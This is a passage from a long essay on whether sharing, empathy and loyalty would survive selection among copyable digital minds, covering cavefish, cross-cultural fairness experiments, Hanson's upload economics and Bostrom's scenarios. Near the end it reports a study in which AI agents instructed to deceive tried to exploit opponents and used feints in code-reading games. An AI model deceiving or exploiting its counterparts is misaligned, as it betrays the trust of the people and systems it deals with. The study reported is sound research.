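Sotala also writes that fish with eyes will lose their sight within a few thousand years in a dark cave. The best-studied case is the Mexican tetra, *Astyanax mexicanus*, which has sighted populations in rivers and blind ones in caves. *The nature and distribution of putative non-functional alleles*, a genetic analysis, suggests that the cave populations arose from only two independent events, and cites evidence that the fish settled in the caves in the Late Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. The fish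 have therefore had longer than the few thousand years Sotala gives, though they may have gone blind well before now.

Darwin attributed the loss of eyes in caves to disuse. The modern version of his idea is that eyes decay because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage them. There is good evidence for some decay. The same analysis found apparently broken versions of four vision genes in cave fish, and in a cave where blind fish interbreed with river fish, individuals that carried more broken genes had more reduced eyes. But decay alone is slow, and river fish keep bringing working genes into many caves. *The importance of selection in the evolution of blindness in cavefish* treats this as the central puzzle, because the immigration should keep blindness from taking over.

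Crosses between cave fish and river fish can help show whether cave fish lost their eyes through decay or through selection against them. *Parallel reduction in expression, but no loss of functional constraint* notes, in reviewing such work, that the cave fish's gene variants consistently make eyes smaller. This points to selection, because under decay alone some variants would be expected to make eyes a little larger and others to make them smaller. The pattern for pigment is different, so decay may explain more of the fish's pale colour than of its blindness.

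It is less certain why eyes should be a disadvantage. Damian Moran and colleagues estimated in 2015 that vision takes about 15 per cent of the energy a young one-gram tetra uses at rest, which would be a serious drawback if food is scarce. But *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* points out that few researchers have checked whether food is scarce in these caves, and that Charles Breder, who had watched the fish there more than almost anyone, doubted that it was. Another possibility is that the genetic signals that enlarge the jaws and multiply the taste buds also shrink the eyes, so that selection for finding their way by touch and taste would destroy the fish's sight as a side effect. Rétaux and Casane (2013), in *Evolution of eye development in the darkness of caves*, conclude that chance and both direct and indirect selection acted together.

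### Traits that stayed

Some traits long outlast the conditions that favoured them. The psychologist Richard Coss studied California ground squirrels whose ancestors had lived without rattlesnakes for tens or even hundreds of thousands of years. The squirrels still recognised snakes and were cautious around them, although they had lost much of their ancestors' resistance to venom. One explanation is that maintaining resistance takes resources every day, whereas a fear of snakes takes none until a snake appears. Another is that the same alertness protects the squirrels from other predators.

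Selection in caves favours smaller eyes in the small crustacean *Gammarus minus*, and its cave populations make less of the light-sensitive proteins than their relatives in springs. Yet the genes for these proteins show no sign that selection has stopped removing harmful mutations. The proteins may have another function, or the populations may not have been in the dark long enough for such mutations to build up. Penguins are a clearer example of an old organ taking on a new function. Their ancestors stopped flying, but their wings became flippers.

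Biology therefore supports a weaker form of premise 2. Traits that burden an organism tend to disappear once they have no use, sometimes quickly. Less burdensome ones can linger, and any trait may last if it has a second use. Sharing means giving something up, so its survival depends on whether it still brings something in return.

### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Human values also pass from person to person by teaching, so they can change much faster than eyes can. The last 12,000 years provide a rough test, because farming and then industry changed how nearly everyone lived. The historian Ian Morris argued in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that values followed how people got energy. He drew on estimates by the geoscientist Earl Cook, who put energy use per person at about 5,000 kilocalories a day among hunters, 26,000 among advanced farmers and 230,000 among Americans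 in 1970.

According to Morris, foragers dislike inequality of power and wealth but tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers think it right that kings rule subjects and husbands rule wives. People who live on fossil fuels reject political and sexual hierarchy, tolerate some inequality of wealth and strongly dislike violence. He explains these differences by cultural selection. Farming societies needed to organise labour and defend land and stores, and those that accepted hierarchy beat those that didn't. Industrial societies did better when they had educated, mobile workers and large peaceful markets. Morris thinks everyone shares a biologically evolved core of values, including fairness, love and a wish to prevent harm, but that what people count as fair changes.

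The book includes replies from several critics. The classicist Richard Seaford attacked the slogan that each age gets the thought it needs as modern ideology. The historian Jonathan Spence doubted that such broad measurements could capture what life was like. Classical Athens is hard to fit into any scheme this simple, because it depended on farming and slavery, yet its male citizens prized political equality.

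The philosopher Christine Korsgaard raised a deeper objection. She distinguished the values people happen to hold from the values they ought to hold, and argued that people can hold a value only if they believe it is right. A peasant who obeys the king because he thinks kings rule justly might stop if he learned that his belief merely suited a grain-based economy. Korsgaard suggested that ideology may have distorted farmers' moral sense, where Morris sees a successful adaptation. His evidence can't settle this, because farmers would praise hierarchy on either account.

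Even so, the pattern fits the conditions listed at the end of the previous section fairly well. Equality of power collapsed because farming allowed a few people to control stores of food and pay soldiers. Most of the other conditions survived. Villagers still had slow-growing children, met the same neighbours every day and faced bad harvests together. The insistence on equality among adults suffered most, while sharing with kin and neighbours continued. This is what we would expect from premise 2, at least for culture.

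### What markets do to fairness

We might expect markets to weaken fairness further, since a buyer and a seller need never meet again. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this idea in 15 small societies of foragers, herders and farmers, and published the first results as *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). They used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, typically at least a day's wages, with an anonymous partner from the same community. If the partner accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. A purely selfish partner would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would offer almost nothing.

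No society behaved that way, but they differed widely. Average offers ranged from 26 per cent among the Machiguenga of Peru, whose families do most of their work alone, to 58 per cent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, who depend on large crews. The Machiguenga almost never refused a low offer. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some players refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there creates a burdensome debt. Together, gains from cooperation outside the family and use of markets accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in average offers. Societies that used markets more made higher offers.

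Henrich's team repeated the work with more careful measurements in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010). They added the dictator game, in which the partner can't refuse the offer, so fear of refusal couldn't explain generosity. The Hadza offered 26 per cent on average, and people in rural Missouri offered 47 per cent. The statistical model predicted offers about ten to twenty percentage points higher in a community that bought all its food than in one that bought none. Members of world religions also tended to offer more.

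The games measure what people do with a windfall when nobody knows who gave what to whom. People who trade with strangers have rules for that situation, but people who share because their neighbours ask them to may not. The findings therefore suggest that markets extended fair dealing to new partners. They are poor evidence of how much people care, and don't show that Missourians are kinder than the Hadza, who share food with one another every day.

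Later work gives this conclusion mixed support. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace (2011) ran a cooperation game in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, an Indian people, and found that the villages differed about as much as whole societies had in earlier studies. They attributed the differences to local circumstances such as village size and migration, so comparing one or two villages per society may exaggerate the role of culture. Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco (2023) avoided that problem by comparing 543 people within 13 villages in Greenland. Those who took part in markets behaved more honestly towards anonymous people and treated fellow villagers and outsiders alike, while the others favoured fellow villagers. The economist Benjamin Enke (2023) studied 943 pre-industrial groups and found that trust and universal moral rules were more prominent in the folklore of societies with trade and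 money. But people who already trust strangers may also find it easier to trade, and neither the Greenland study nor Enke's fully rules this out.

A laboratory experiment seemed to show that markets erode moral values, but a later study traced the effect to repetition. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered German students ten euros if they would let a mouse be killed. Some 46 per cent of those deciding alone took the money, but over 70 per cent of sellers in an experimental market agreed to a trade for that amount or less. The traders had faced the choice repeatedly, and Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) found that people who decided alone became equally callous when they had to decide as often.

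### From kin to strangers

Loyalty changed in a similar way. In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems* (2019), Enke found that people who live among extended kin and marry within the group tend to be loyal to the local group and distrust outsiders. In societies with looser family ties, people tend to trust strangers more and hold moral rules meant for everyone. Jonathan Schulz, Henrich and colleagues (2019) proposed that Europe developed this looser pattern because the medieval Western Church banned marriage between cousins, which gradually broke up large kin groups and left people to rely on guilds, towns and other associations of non-relatives. Regions that had spent longer under the Church had weaker kin ties and more trust in strangers. In a later book, Henrich added that Italians gave more blood in provinces where cousins seldom married.

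These correlations are suggestive, but neighbouring regions also share laws, languages and wars, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points. If the explanation is right, trust in strangers grew partly because an institution dismantled older loyalties. Someone who valued the clan would count that as a loss, and people who praise universal morality tend to overlook it.

Sharing also moved into institutions. The economic historian Peter Lindert found that in 1880 hardly any government spent even one per cent of national income on pensions, health care and poor relief. Rich countries now spend about a fifth. Most of that money goes to people the taxpayers will never meet, and they have to pay it, so the growth in spending is poor evidence of how willing people are to share.

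### Hanson on cultural drift

Hanson argues in *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) and many shorter posts that relaxed selection is already affecting culture. Some parts of culture, such as tools and business methods, can vary within a society, and people copy the ones that work. Other parts, such as basic norms and ideas of what deserves admiration, function only if a whole society shares them, so selection can improve them only by favouring some societies over others.

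In Hanson's view, cultural selection was strong for most of history because there were thousands of small peasant cultures, and famine, disease and conquest eliminated those with harmful norms. Today the world's elites increasingly share one culture, so there is little variety, and wealth and peace keep societies alive whatever their norms. Activists also change norms faster than before, and technology changes which norms a society needs. Hanson compares the result to a species in which mutation continues but selection hardly acts. His chief evidence is the fall in birth rates. At South Korea's 2023 rate of 0.72 children per woman, each generation would be about a third the size of the one before. He expects fertile, insular groups such as the Amish to eventually inherit much of the world. The Amish have grown from about 5,000 in 1900 to some 400,000.

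This argument is weakest where it infers drift from falling birth rates. Random drift should take different societies in different directions, but birth rates have fallen almost everywhere that incomes, cities and schooling for women have grown, which looks more like a shared response to similar conditions. Hanson can answer that a single world culture would also drift in a single direction, but then birth rates alone can't show whether his explanation or a rival one is right. By "maladaptive" he also means only bad at lasting and multiplying, so a norm can be maladaptive and still be good, as a norm of caring for the incurably ill might be.

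In earlier posts, from 2010, Hanson proposed another account that fits the history better. He argued that farming societies used religion, shame and the threat of hunger to make people work hard, obey and stay put, despite inclinations inherited from foragers. As people grew rich, the threats lost their force and the older inclinations returned, including a dislike of bosses and a taste for leisure and travel. If he is right, the farmers' norms were a cultural adaptation that faded when its conditions disappeared, while the forager dispositions lasted through some 400 generations in which society often punished them.

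### Did the dispositions last, or only the brain?

A comforting reading of history so far is that the core dispositions survived two enormous changes and only their expression altered. Much the same emotional capacities let a person feel for a neighbour, a fellow believer or a famine victim on television. A less comforting reading is that these dispositions lasted because nobody could edit or copy a brain, so children kept inheriting roughly the same nervous system and culture had to work with it. If so, the record is evidence of how slowly brains change, and we can infer little from it about a world in which people can change them at will.

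The rates given earlier help to judge between the two. Industry has lasted about ten generations. Even if sympathy had cost its carriers one per cent of their offspring throughout, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers would have fallen by only a tenth, so the survival of sympathy under industry proves almost nothing. Farming has lasted long enough to matter. Over 400 generations the same cost would have cut the ratio to less than a fiftieth, and in that time selection did spread the ability to digest milk in adulthood through several herding populations. Sympathy depends on many genes and on upbringing, so it would have changed more slowly than this. Still, its survival suggests that among farmers it either went on paying or cost very little. (Nobody can measure how sympathetic people were before farming, so a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed.)

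Both readings are partly true. Sympathy probably remained advantageous among farmers because most of the conditions that had favored it persisted, and it has lasted into industrial life largely because brains haven't had time to change. Bostrom makes the second point about reproduction, arguing that if technology and society froze in their present state, people would probably evolve preferences that suit it, such as a direct desire for many children or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Uploading would remove the delay, since copies of a mind could multiply in days or less.

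### The survivors' record

Bostrom's first objection to what he calls the Panglossian view, which trusts the long record of success, is that the record comes from a biased sample. The name comes from the teacher in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life arises, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origin. Observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken run of success, just as they would if success were nearly certain everywhere. Both hypotheses predict the same record for anyone able to read it, so the record gives no reason to prefer the optimistic one. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect.

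His example concerns the rise of intelligent life, and it doesn't transfer fully to human values. If sympathy had died out under the pharaohs, there would still have been people to write histories, so its survival is evidence of some toughness. But history has a related bias. People judge past changes by the values that came out of them, so they tend to describe those changes as progress, whichever values won. A forager who refused to bow to anyone would have seen the first kingdoms as a moral disaster, and a devout medieval farmer might say the same about us.

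Bostrom's other objection, which doesn't depend on biased samples, is that the forces behind past progress may stop producing it when conditions change, even if that progress was close to inevitable. Farmers and factory workers still had bodies that took some twenty years to raise and minds that nobody could duplicate, so no period of history has tested what happens to sympathy without those constraints.

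## Selection among minds that can be copied

Premise 3 is that uploading and digital competition remove the conditions under which sharing, empathy and loyalty were advantageous. Hanson (1994) worked out most of the economics behind this premise in *If Uploads Come First*. He assumed that engineers would learn to copy brains well before they understood them, so the first uploads would have ordinary human minds.

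### How copying lowers wages

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills and memories but none of her possessions. She doesn't mind having a double or not having one, so she agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. That depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living. If she expects wages well above that minimum, she agrees even if the copy has to take out a loan to buy its own hardware.

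The same reasoning applies to each further copy until contract lawyers earn only the least she would accept. Most uploaded lawyers may find the idea repugnant and refuse, but this makes little difference, because a few willing lawyers can supply the entire market, provided there are too many of them to agree on a price. Many lawyers then lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than before, and a large fraction of those working are copies of one woman.

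In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson said wages would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs a million dollars, each copy must earn back 100,000 dollars when there are ten copies, but only one dollar when there are a million. Wages for common jobs would therefore be little more than the cost of running the hardware.

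Economic growth can't keep wages up for long if minds can be copied freely. Human incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy grew faster than the population. People have few children and take years to raise them, so the population grew slowly. If an upload and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be about a billion of them after 30 weeks. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, so a population that kept doubling at a steady rate would eventually outgrow those resources. He concludes that a guaranteed income for every copy would soon bankrupt whoever offered it.

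Hanson thinks that if people's values stayed as they are, wages would stop falling before they reached bare subsistence, because few people who would make productive uploads would agree to work for so little. But as wages fall, only the more willing uploads keep copying. Lenders speed this up by looking for capable people with "extreme and pliable values", who are the most likely to repay. This selection acts on differences that already exist between people, so it needs no new mutations and could be over quickly. After that, values could change only as fast as minds drift with age or adapt to hardship.

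Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour, in the long run, whatever gives a lineage the best financial return, including leisure if rest makes a worker more productive. Uploads that simply love having copies would multiply for a while and then run out of money. Selection would also remove "frills", his term for consumption that doesn't earn back its cost. He thinks the wish for children would be the hardest value to change, yet children would be a poor investment when an adult can be copied. If uploads stopped raising children, empathy would, on Hrdy's account, lose one of its original supports.

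A gift is also a much bigger sacrifice near subsistence. If a copy earns 102 dollars and pays 100 in rent, it has two dollars left to save towards making another copy. If it gives one dollar away, it loses less than one per cent of its income but half of what it could have saved.

Hanson later gave a less severe estimate. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once technicians have scanned a thousand competing people and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds. An upload at the top of that range would still have considerable slack. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading-group discussion of a later book by Bostrom, Hanson argued that uploads could live on low wages without hunger, cold or sickness, in surroundings that humans would find luxurious. Another participant replied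 that uploads who cared about their surroundings would lose out to those who cared only about the job.

### Bostrom's two scenarios

That reply is close to the scenario Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun". People enjoy jokes, love, games, dancing and friendship because the inclinations behind them were adaptive in the past. Perhaps what pays in future is only intense, repetitive work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers would still be conscious, but their lives would contain hardly anything that we think makes life worth living. (Play might survive as costly display, which bears on premise 4.)

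In his other scenario, "The Mindless Outsourcers", neuroscientists learn to separate a mind into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so the market rewards standardisation. An upload starts by renting arithmetic for its accounts, then hires a language module to phrase its thoughts, and finally hands its personal decisions to an executive module that reads its goals and manages its affairs. Uploads that still do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans, and they gradually lose out to the others. Bostrom compares the systems that remain to companies, which most people assume have no feelings beyond those of the people in them. A world made up only of such systems could be rich and extremely clever but have nobody in it to benefit.

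This scenario depends on outsourcing being cheaper than thinking for oneself. The economist Ronald Coase, whom Bostrom cites, argued in 1937 that firms exist because finding and supervising outside suppliers often costs more than doing the work in-house. Minds could face the same choice. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case bundles of modules roughly the size of a human mind would be the most efficient. But he argues that we have no good reason to count on this, since human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons.

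It is even less certain that consciousness would disappear. People have handed arithmetic to calculators without becoming any less conscious. For consciousness to disappear, uploads would have to give up whatever part of the mind produces feeling, and the resulting network of modules would also have to be unconscious. Nobody knows how to test either condition. The drudgery scenario requires only that minds which spend all their time working multiply faster than others.

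Outsourcing could also let sharing continue without the disposition to share, even if everyone stayed conscious. An upload might let its executive module handle its friendships, and the module might send gifts because the friends' modules send gifts back. The uploads could then keep exchanging gifts without being fond of each other.

### A value that costs one per cent

Suppose again that sharing reduces growth by one per cent in each round of copying, so that the ratio of sharers to non-sharers falls by one per cent each time. If sharers fall from 99 per cent of the population to one per cent, the ratio goes from 99:1 to 1:99, a fall by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801. That takes ln(9,801) / −ln(0.99), or about 914, rounds.

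The table shows how long this takes for different costs, with rounds of 25 years, roughly a human generation, and rounds of one week.

| Cost per round | Rounds from 99% to 1% | At 25 years a round | At a week a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,186 | 230,000 years | 176 years |
| 1% | 914 | 23,000 years | 17.5 years |
| 10% | 87 | 2,200 years | 1.7 years |

With a one per cent disadvantage, the human case takes about twice as long as farming has existed, while the weekly case takes less time than raising a child. Most of the change comes in the middle of the process. After four and a half years of weekly rounds, about 90 per cent would still be sharers, but little more than eight years later only 10 per cent would be.

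The weekly figure holds only if sharers lose as much growth in a short round as in a long one. If they instead lose one per cent of growth per year, they lose only about a fiftieth of that in each weekly round, and the change takes some 914 years. The larger loss is more plausible for fast minds. Hanson expects uploads typically to run about a thousand times as fast as human brains, so each would live through some 19 years in a calendar week, long enough for a small disadvantage to add up. The loss might also depend on how many others share, since a gift is more likely to be returned in a generous population.

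The calculation also assumes that copies keep the values of their originals, although some may change their minds as they learn. If half a per cent of non-sharers took up sharing in every round and no sharers gave it up, conversion and selection would balance with sharers at half the population, so sharers would never die out. With weekly rounds, that means converting nearly a quarter of non-sharers every year, which is a high rate of persuasion. Any sharers who gave up sharing would speed up the decline.

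Slack matters because selection acts against generosity only if giving reduces the number of copies the giver makes. The woman with the stew doesn't have fewer children because she fed a friend. If uploads had spare money that they wouldn't have used to make more uploads, their generosity wouldn't reduce their numbers either. A government could also change the result by limiting copying or taxing the more efficient types. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* proposed treating a family of copies as one citizen, with one vote and one basic income, so that a family that copied itself recklessly would impoverish only itself. Others replied that less efficient families would still need protection from more efficient ones, and that this requires a monopoly on power.

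### Two ways to be outcompeted

The model gives the proportion of sharers in the population but not their number, and Bostrom's two senses of "outcompeted" differ in what happens to that number. If there is only enough hardware for a million copies, the sharers drop from 990,000 to 10,000 after 914 rounds, and to about one after another 914. They are outcompeted in the usual biological sense of dying out.

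Now suppose the supply of hardware keeps growing, so that non-sharers can increase by two per cent a round and sharers by just under one per cent. After 914 rounds the sharers still make up only one per cent of the population, but there are about 7,400 times as many of them as at the start. This can happen without any of them being harmed. But they have been outcompeted in Bostrom's other sense, because others own nearly everything.

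Secure property could keep a group in the second situation, since people who live off what they own don't have to compete for wages. The economist Bryan Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come to agree almost completely on such a future, in which biological humans live comfortably while far more numerous machine minds earn only enough to survive. In his 1994 article, Hanson advised readers who didn't want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

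Bostrom has several doubts about relying on property and free choice. Stronger rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents through a coup or by influencing legislation. Property rights don't yet cover most of space, and efficient agents would probably claim it first. Even secure owners may change their minds or have heirs who want something else. Millions of people might want kind and playful minds to exist in the far future, yet each could leave the others to pay for them.

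### Hanson's human uploads

*The Age of Em* describes a society that is poor and competitive but still recognisably human. Hanson expects it to stay human mainly because brains are too complicated to redesign. Engineers can run a brain without understanding it, just as they can run an old program on a new computer, but they can make only limited adjustments to it. He told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that uploads inherit their desires from the "spaghetti code" that evolution gave humans, and so keep mostly the human range of desires, even those that no longer serve any function.

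Hanson expects most uploads to descend from a few hundred extremely productive people. All the copies of one person form a clan, and its members trust one another more than we trust our families. Employers usually copy whole teams, whose members socialise mainly with one another and retire or end together. Uploads may suppress sex, but Hanson thinks they will probably still want romantic partners. They work perhaps 12 hours a day, are more religious than we are, and care more about honour and hierarchy and less about leisure and sharing. In this scenario loyalty thrives, while sharing survives within clans and teams but loses prestige as an ideal.

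This picture supports only part of premise 3. Copying removes two of the conditions that favoured human values, the irreplaceable body and slow reproduction. Power also becomes less equal, since Hanson expects faster uploads to form higher social classes, and uploads on the same team may be able to read the surface of one another's minds. Yet teammates who spend their whole lives together meet again more reliably than members of any forager band, and they share nearly all their risks. Repeated meetings and shared risks best explain sharing and loyalty between unrelated people. But Hanson expects most work to go to copies that last a day or less, and a copy that will be gone tonight can't expect anyone to return a favour, though its lineage might benefit.

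Hanson's timescale also supports his view. He expects the whole era to last only a year or two by the calendar, although its inhabitants would experience it as thousands of years. Over two years, a one per cent disadvantage in each weekly round would reduce sharers only from 99 to 97 per cent of the population. In his scenario, then, the choice of which few hundred people to copy probably affects values far more than the slow competition that follows.

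Caplan objected to this part of Hanson's book, arguing that employers would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with minimal personal lives who serve without complaint (Econlib, 2016). If so, he argued, most of Hanson's detail is roughly the opposite of what would happen, and discussing uploads' love lives is silly, as he put it in a shorter list of criticisms.

Hanson, by contrast, says the most productive people tend to be married, agreeable, extraverted and religious as well as hard-working. The disagreement is partly factual, but facts about people today may not settle it. Marriage may make people more productive, or productive people may just find partners more easily. An employer who could run trial copies of thousands of candidates wouldn't have to guess, and might find that a brilliant loner did best. Hanson's 1994 article, in which lenders look for extreme and pliable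 values, is closer to Caplan's view than Hanson's book is.

Employers might also copy loving people without giving them any time for love. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a way to do this in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). One upload spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a happy life and starts work in good spirits, but at any moment 99.9 per cent of the uploads are working. If the woman with the stew were the original, each copy would remember a lovely evening with her friend but be deleted before it could have another. Her affection would survive in every copy because it makes her a cheerful worker, but it would lead to almost no acts of friendship.

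### When editing improves

If human values last because minds are hard to edit, they are safe only until editing becomes easy. Alexander doubts it would stay hard for long. Brain research is slow today because opening a living brain is dangerous and experimenting on people is wrong. A researcher could give a thousand copies of one uploaded person different treatments and use a saved file to restore any that were harmed. Hanson raised this possibility in 1994, writing that crude methods such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, rerun from identical starting points, might change values even faster. He didn't advocate this, but he thought somebody would do it if it worked.

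Alexander considers several edits that are cruder than redesigning a mind. Hanson's book allows for a switch that turns off sexual desire, and some antidepressants now have a similar effect. A simulated stimulant could act only on the circuits for attention, without side effects on a body. An employer who controlled a worker's reward centre could make any task the only thing the worker wanted to do. With all of these in use, Alexander expects that workers would not fall in love, and he sees almost no difference between an upload society and what he calls an "Ascended Economy", in which automated companies produce goods for other automated companies and serve no purpose beyond growth.

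Hanson replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, that Alexander seemed to share the usual forager preference for leisure. The two also disagree on the factual question of how much one can remove from a human mind before it stops working well. Hanson thinks the brain is so complex that uploads are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations, for example towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest, including those that support social life and those we share with most mammals. Empathy is one of these if de Waal was right that it began with mammalian parenthood.

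This defence protects the capacity for empathy better than it protects generosity. An upload might need its full ability to sense what others feel to work in a team or please a customer, but still do better with a slightly weaker urge to help. Weakening an urge is probably also easier than removing an ability.

Hanson doesn't claim to know what happens after that. In 1994 he wrote that the upload era would end when people could substantially modify minds, merge copies or split off parts of them, and that it was particularly hard to see past that point. He told Horgan much the same 22 years later. He expected his book to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if its key assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent in any case. His account therefore gives some reason to expect human feelings to survive the first stage of uploading, but very little reason to expect them to survive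 good tools for modifying minds.

### Rewriting one's own desires

People with good editing tools could lose their values even if nobody competed with them. Drugs already reduce appetite in people who wish they were less hungry. More precise tools might reduce grief, jealousy or distress at other people's pain. A nurse might turn down her sympathy a little because it keeps her awake, be glad that she did, and later turn it down again. If each edit removed 5 per cent of her remaining concern for others, about 8 per cent would be left after 50 edits. She would have approved of every edit, though the result might have horrified her at the start. The technology that people consult about such edits could also influence which edits they want next, and then make them.

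Competition pushes everyone toward whatever gives an advantage, but voluntary editing has no such common direction. Some people would surely make themselves kinder, so values might become more varied across a population instead of declining together. But sympathy is painful, and people may be more inclined to remove a painful trait than to strengthen it.

One reply is that people have a good reason to leave their deepest values alone. An objection to Hanson in Cato Unbound (2014) is that it is unclear why anyone would alter their core psychology and so make their successors alien to them. A woman who loves her friends has a reason, by her present values, to refuse a pill that would end that love, because taking it would be bad for her friends. This reasoning protects people better against one drastic change than against many small ones, and it doesn't stop people who dislike their current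 values from changing them.

When Bostrom's paper appeared in 2004, Sebastian Hagen wrote on a mailing list that an all-work mind "may well be among the first things" he would make of himself after uploading. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that this could mean either that Hagen would stop wanting leisure, which would change his goals, or that he would remove subjective experience altogether, which would change how he reasons. Wilson thought that a mind without experience could no longer use empathy but could still predict other people by calculation. He also claimed that it would always be more efficient, but his only support was a general argument that human minds are badly designed.

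Bostrom suggests a precaution he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an upload could make a copy and give it the power to reverse the change within a certain time if the copy judged that things had got worse. This would catch a sudden mistake but might miss gradual value drift, because if the upload makes a new overseer before each edit, every overseer has already accepted all the earlier ones. The upload could instead keep its first copy as the judge, but then a mind that had learned nothing since could overrule everything its successors had come to understand.

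## Whether competition can sustain cooperative values

According to premise 4, nothing in a world of competing digital minds would reward sharing, empathy or loyalty. The AI researcher Beren Millidge challenged this in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He pointed out that humans evolved kindness and love under severe Malthusian competition, so such competition does not always destroy values.

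### How competition could make values again

Millidge argues that cooperation is a strong way to compete. A group that works together can usually beat individuals who fight alone, provided it can deal with members who take the benefits and give nothing. He thinks many human values help groups do this. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy leads them to resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to punish. Societies then turn these drives into ideals they can teach, such as justice and charity. His main modern example is liberalism, which lets people with different beliefs work together. Liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. If many AIs compete and none dominates, they will have to deal with cheats too, and Millidge thinks they may arrive at similar solutions.

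He also doubts that competition leaves only one kind of winner. Plankton live in a nearly uniform ocean and compete for the same sunlight, yet they remain very diverse. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. This is a good answer to the fear that everything will end up identical, but it gives less reason to expect kindness to survive, because rare types survive this way only if being rare helps them, and a rare cooperator usually has nobody to cooperate with.

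The prisoner's dilemma shows how much that matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Suppose most of a population always defects and a few play "tit for tat", which cooperates at first and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players get 30 points each and two defectors get 10 each. When the types meet, tit for tat gets 9 and the defector gets 14. If players meet at random, tit for tat does better on average once it makes up more than a seventeenth of the population. If matches last only three rounds, it needs more than a third, and in matches of two rounds it never does better. Cooperation can therefore spread from a small minority, but only if matches last long enough, and a population that starts even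 slightly below the threshold moves toward defection.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit for tat famous with computer tournaments around 1980. *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the engineer J. Storrs Hall's 2007 book *Beyond AI*, draws on those tournaments to argue that AIs have a very good chance of being more moral than people. Hall wrote that cheating benefits the cheater only in the short run, and that a more intelligent mind is more likely to see this. He cited World Bank figures showing that natural resources make up 26 per cent of wealth in poor countries but only 2 per cent in rich ones, where most wealth consists of skills and trustworthy institutions. These figures support the claim that honest societies do well, but they are weaker evidence that intelligence makes anyone honest towards outsiders, since several countries with excellent courts at home also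 ran empires.

Both writers think competition can sustain cooperative values only under certain conditions. Millidge's conditions include roughly equal power, gains from trade, some way of catching cheats, and memory of past dealings. Digital life would strengthen some of these conditions and weaken others.

### Readable code and lasting records

Software can show a partner in advance how it will behave. Suppose two strangers play a prisoner's dilemma only once, and each submits a program that reads the other's code before it moves. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get 3 points each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, and game theorists call such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. Cooperating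 is in both players' interest even if they never meet again. But a single changed character would end the cooperation, so theorists have also studied programs that cooperate when they can prove something about how the other will act.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read strategic code. They gave models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model answered correctly for about 88 per cent of the strategies with their names hidden, and about 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. They then had AI agents write programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, and each could study its opponent's previous program. Agents told to deceive when it helped tried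 to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they didn't earn substantially more than their opponents.

This is encouraging, but it concerns short programs, and a large neural network is much harder to read than a page of Python. An earlier experiment that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite found that transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not settle on cooperation. An owner could also publish one program and run another, so readable code helps only if partners can check that it is the code being run.

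Promises become much more reliable when AIs can check them. Hall expects AIs to offer what he calls open-source guarantees of behaviour, and Bostrom suggests that minds might even bind themselves permanently to an alliance. Millidge notes that people get away with old betrayals because others forget them, whereas an AI might remember every dealing it ever had. Hall adds that a being with no natural lifespan can't expect to die before anyone discovers its betrayals.

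### New names, short lives and unequal power

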